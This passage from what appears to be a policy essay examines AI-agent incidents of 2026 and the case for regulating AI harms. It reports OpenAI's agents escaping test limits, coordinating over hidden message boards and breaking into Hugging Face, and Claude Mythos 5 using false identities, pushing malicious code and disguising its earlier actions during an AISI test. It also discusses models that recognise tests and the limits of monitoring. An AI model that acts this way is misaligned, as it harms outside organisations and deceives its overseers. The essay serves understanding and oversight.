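OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. An agent left the first message for others on 12 May, during training, and another reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not know how significant they were. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July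 the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. Security staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and OpenAI restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

The intrusion into Hugging Face began on about 10 July, and the company disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and its staff began stopping the tests that day. They connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

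The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into the systems of a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and into a user's account at a third service. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to its released software, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

This was a loss of control, because the agents acted outside their limits for weeks and regained internet access after the first repair. It was much less severe than the kind people fear, since OpenAI could still switch everything off once it understood what was happening. OpenAI then quarantined the research model, delayed some training and tightened isolation and monitoring.

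On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

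### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, deliberately gave the agents it was testing access to the internet. It also switched off the developers' filters against misuse, because it wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

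Nine of those runs used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 AISI runs with that model. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, and when challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The tenth run used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35 with that model.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test system on 28 July, and the institute stopped all the runs within about an hour. It found that no harm had resulted, mainly because the maintainer refused the code and a member of the public, suspicious of it, opened it only in a secure environment. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

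The design of the test explains some of this behaviour. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and a mistake in the instructions for some runs made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But agents also broke the limits in runs where they had what they needed. The test conditions were unusual, so nine runs in 43 is not an estimate of how often the model would do this for an ordinary customer.

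Anthropic then checked whether its own tests had gone wrong in the same way. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and on 30 July disclosed three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. In each case, the model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left it connected. In August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

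| Incident in 2026 | First known step outside the limits | When the operator recognised it | Delay | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | 12 May | 20 July | 69 days | Intrusions at Hugging Face and elsewhere, some private data taken |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | None found |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | About 7 months | Unauthorised access to another organisation's system |

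### Present harms measured in 2025 and 2026

Over the same period, chatbots, fraud and hiring software affected far more people. Some of the best figures concern children. Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in spring 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion. About a third of those users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

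OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations showing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that was roughly 1.2 million people, including adults. The figure measures distress among users rather than harm the chatbot caused, since many of them would have been suicidal anyway. Several families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers, and lawyers in those cases can examine the conversations. No one has a reliable count of how many deaths a chatbot contributed to or helped to prevent.

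Fraud is easier to measure in money. The FBI's complaint centre linked more than 22,000 reports in 2025 to AI, with losses of about $893 million, or about 4% of the nearly $21 billion that people reported losing to internet crime. The true share is probably higher, because victims often cannot tell that a voice or message was artificial. Some of the money would have been lost to older kinds of fraud anyway, so the total does not show how much extra fraud AI caused.

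In May 2025 a federal judge in California let older applicants bring a collective age-discrimination claim against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen candidates. Workday said in the case that employers had used its tools to reject 1.1 billion applications. Most of those rejections may have been fair, but a single fault in software used this widely could affect a great many applicants. In an experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people chose candidates using simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations were severely biased by race, participants followed them about 90% of the time, which suggests that having a person make the final decision is a weak safeguard.

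Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found in August 2025 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Two months later, Yale's Budget Lab looked at the whole American labour market and found no discernible disruption. Both findings can be right, because young workers in exposed occupations such as programming and customer service are a small part of the workforce.

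Present harms have so far done much more damage than the July incidents. This is a good reason to spend money on present harms now, but it is poor evidence about the size of future risks, because a count of past damage made in June 2026 would have shown zero for a Hugging Face attack.

The figures above come from a charity, a company describing its own users, a police complaint line and academics with access to payroll records. They use different definitions, and most cannot separate harm that AI caused from harm that would have happened without it. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) propose a standardised, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. They think Washington has been arguing about whether to slow AI down when it should be arguing about how to measure what AI does.

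The history of cars supports them, since poor crash records helped manufacturers keep blaming drivers. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, finds a similar gap for AI, with far more money and attention going to assessing systems before release than to monitoring them in use. Even the vocabulary for monitoring released systems is undeveloped.

Independent checking would be especially useful where companies now report on themselves, as OpenAI did with its suicide estimate. But a register of harms can record only harm that has already occurred, so it would have to include near misses such as AISI's to help assess future risks. After the Hugging Face attack, METR made a related proposal, asking companies to log cases of agents defying their developers' intentions and to investigate the worst in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR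 urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Who changed their mind

In 2023, Bill Gates compared AI with cars to reassure people. In August 2026, he wrote that comparisons with past innovations are misleading. His change of opinion proves little about AI, but the comparison with cars has lost its best-known advocate.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) revise their thesis that AI is a normal technology but do not abandon it. They say they made three mistakes. They had concentrated on what happens once people use AI widely and paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how uneven AI's abilities are, and so had not foreseen how quickly it would improve at computer attacks.

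These concessions matter because slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not protect against an agent that does damage before its developer has released it. AI is also unusually well suited to computer attacks, since an agent can tell at once whether it has broken into a system.

Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless think the incidents support their *continuity hypothesis*, which holds that AI failures grow gradually and become visible before they become disastrous. The agents were far from causing serious harm when their behaviour became public, and they were bad at hiding what they had done. The public reaction was fierce even though the damage was small.

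The incidents fit that hypothesis, but they also fit the outside investigator's fear that there may be no further warning. Anyone who expects a sudden disaster from more capable agents would also expect less capable ones to cause small, clumsy incidents first. The two views differ about what happens as agents improve, which a few months of cases cannot show. If later incidents do somewhat more damage but remain easy to notice, they will support Kapoor and Narayanan's view.

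On 10 November the two men and Rishi Bommasani announced STABL, a research organisation. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe advanced AI as a transformative general-purpose technology whose effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI does. They want many kinds of defence against its risks and say that resilience, which they consider the most neglected, "must become central". They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they do not rely on restricting access or on making every model behave well.

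They also plan to test claims that AI will soon improve itself. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep advancing fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check and more slowly on open-ended ones. That would ease worries about an early explosion in AI research more than worries about computer security, where results are easy to check.

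### Those who would rely on existing law

Some critics thought that the events of the summer had produced a panic. Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, argued that existing laws and regulations, with some changes, are enough. He thought that people who want a comprehensive AI law and people who want the industry to regulate itself both mistakenly treat AI as one technology, rather than as a tool with separate applications in fields such as medicine, commerce and national security.

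Lind took support from two unlikely allies. On 19 September President Trump wrote that the government could deal with bad uses of AI through the existing criminal and civil justice system. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, wrote that prosecutors can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous or defective products, and that talk of new legal regimes should not distract from this. But Khan's position does not go as far as Lind's, because she said that officials could pursue new rules "alongside enforcing existing laws", which is compatible with a new law on AI.

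Lind's approach works well for many present harms. A biased hiring tool is an employment problem, and a fake voice on the telephone is usually ordinary fraud. The Hugging Face attack is a harder case. The model was in a laboratory and had no customers, so it fell into none of his sectors. Laws against computer crime usually require that someone intended the intrusion, and no person did. Hugging Face could perhaps sue for negligence, but only after the damage was done.

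He is more persuasive about self-regulation. He objects that most of the successes its supporters cite come from industries that could do the public relatively little harm. One exception he allows is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body that crash-tests cars for insurers. But it works alongside compulsory federal standards, so it is not an example of an industry regulating itself without the state.

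Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator who once compared regulating AI with regulating the wind, has also come to focus on the companies that build AI. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, an essay for Brookings, he says he wants to ensure that laboratories make decisions in the public interest. Opinion at Brookings varies, but its 2025 essay that put urgent harms first still called it "crucial" for policymakers to understand the existential threat.

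The computer scientist Cal Newport had raised a more basic objection in November 2025, arguing that people who reason at length about what a superintelligence would do can forget that they only assumed somebody would build one. The July incidents do not refute his objection, because none of them involved a superintelligence. They did show that an AI can cause trouble without being superintelligent, since an agent that was merely good at computing and very persistent broke into another company.

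### Small and visible early harms

The case for controlling harms after they are identified depends on the six conditions derived earlier from the theory and history of regulation. To begin with, early harms must be small and people must notice them.

The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that agents' early failures can be visible and recoverable. Nobody died, the affected organisations recovered, and the public knew about the Hugging Face attack within days. Harm to children from chatbots has also become visible through lawsuits and surveys.

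But people noticed the agents partly because the agents were clumsy. OpenAI's overloaded one of the company's own services, and AISI's set off an alarm by sending unusual traffic. More skilful agents would make fewer such mistakes. The January incident was no larger than the others, and Anthropic still took about seven months to find it. The company found it only because it had kept the records and searched them again.

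Other harms from AI give less warning. The first biological attack planned with a model's help might be a large one. An unfair hiring tool can mark down thousands of applicants without any one of them seeing a reason to complain. The condition holds best for agents that are still bad at concealing what they do, and worst for the rarest disasters and routine discrimination.

### Tracing harm to a cause

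Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had better records than investigators of a car crash usually have. They recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions over four and a half days. Because the agents wrote out their reasoning, OpenAI could also see where they had considered whether an action was allowed. It found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during training, which gave it a specific problem to correct.

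It is easier to find out what an agent did than why it did it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created AISI's test in simulation and studied the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

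If a model's stated reasons are unreliable, an engineer who corrects them may leave the real cause in place. An inspector who found a bare wire in 1889 did not have this difficulty, because the wire itself was the danger.

Present harms vary just as much. Investigators can trace a sexual deepfake to the product that made it, as they did with Grok. They can read a teenager's conversations with a chatbot but cannot observe what would have happened without those conversations. It is harder still to show that AI kept a graduate from finding work, since interest rates and earlier overhiring may explain part of the fall in jobs for young programmers.

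### Recovering from harm

Everyone affected by the July incidents could recover. Companies can replace stolen passwords, rebuild servers and remove malicious code, although they cannot make private data secret again. OpenAI could also end the attack by stopping its own model, because nobody else had a copy.

That last protection may be temporary. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If thousands of people had downloaded such a model, no company could quarantine it, and victims would have to stop each attack separately.

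A society can recover from a large wave of fraud and, with much greater suffering, from a severe epidemic. People disagree most about whether it could recover from a more capable AI that resisted correction, and nothing that happened in 2026 tested this. The agents did not try to stop OpenAI from shutting them down, which is mildly reassuring, but they had little reason to resist because they were trying to pass a test that would soon end.

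### Exposure and the control lag

Some AI harms spread much faster than electricity or cars did. The Internet Watch Foundation identified about 265 times as many AI-generated abuse videos in 2025 as in 2024. Growth at that rate means doubling roughly every six and a half weeks, though some of the increase may reflect where the foundation's analysts looked. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled in less than a year.

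Governments have sometimes made rules quickly too. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024, in the best-known early case of a child's death linked to a companion chatbot. California's law on companion chatbots took effect just under two years later, in January 2026. Under the harm formula from the discussion of control lag, a product whose use doubles every year does about 1.9 times as much harm over a two-year lag as one whose use doubles every six years, and about 10 times as much over a six-year lag. Fast growth is therefore manageable if governments act within a year or two, but the EU's rules on hiring tools will arrive at least nine years after the first recognisable harm.

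The calculation makes California look better than it should, because a law that has taken effect may not have reduced the harm. On the other hand, businesses have adopted AI more slowly than consumers.

AI agents can do harm much faster than any legislature can respond. OpenAI's agents went from one foothold at Hugging Face to wide access within about two days. Once such an attack begins, only monitoring and isolation that are already in place can limit it, and OpenAI now wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents do.

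### Detection and tests

Some AI models recognise tests, although nobody designed them to cheat. A car behaves differently under inspection only if its maker has programmed it to, as Volkswagen did. Recognising tests could make a model look more dangerous than it is in use, if it behaves worse in what it takes for a simulation, or safer, if it behaves better because it is being examined.

Both possibilities arose after AISI's test. Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were simulated, so someone could argue that it would have left them alone if it had known they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to accept that excuse, and to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model calls the situation a simulation. Their advice is reasonable because the people were real and the model's reasons for doubting this were invalid.

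Newer models attacked less often in the repeated tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and a parallel investigation by AISI (2026) both examined the behaviour, but the two organisations disagreed about why it had improved. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the newer models might have been trained better, or they might have detected that they were in a test. If two organisations with this much access cannot agree on whether a model has become safer or better at detecting tests, an outside inspector could hardly certify it from its behaviour alone.

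There is still evidence that the condition partly holds. The agents wrote down their plans, left messages where investigators could find them and made poor attempts to hide what they did. Ordinary security tools caught two of the incidents. A government could require developers to keep such records and let outsiders examine them. That will help as long as the agents' written reasoning remains a fair guide to what they do.

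### Power and the will to act

OpenAI had the technical power to stop its agents in May or June and needed no new law to do so, but its staff did not recognise how serious the warnings were.

Everyone involved acted quickly once the incidents became public. AISI stopped allowing open internet access by default in its tests and began to build monitoring that can interrupt a test while it runs. Regulators in Europe and the United States already had legal powers over the largest developers, as New York's officials had over the wire companies in 1889, and began to use those powers.

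Legislators' willingness to act on present harms has depended heavily on who suffers, and a visible, sympathetic victim still seems to matter more than the number of people affected. Legislators on both sides of the Atlantic acted quickly against sexual deepfakes and chatbots that endanger children, while Colorado dropped a legal duty to prevent discrimination before it took effect.

Even a well-publicised warning can come too late to prevent a similar incident elsewhere. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had escaped a test and attacked an outside company. Four days later, the first unsanctioned attack began in AISI's test, which still had open internet access. The institute has since admitted that it did not reconsider the risk of that access quickly enough as the models improved.
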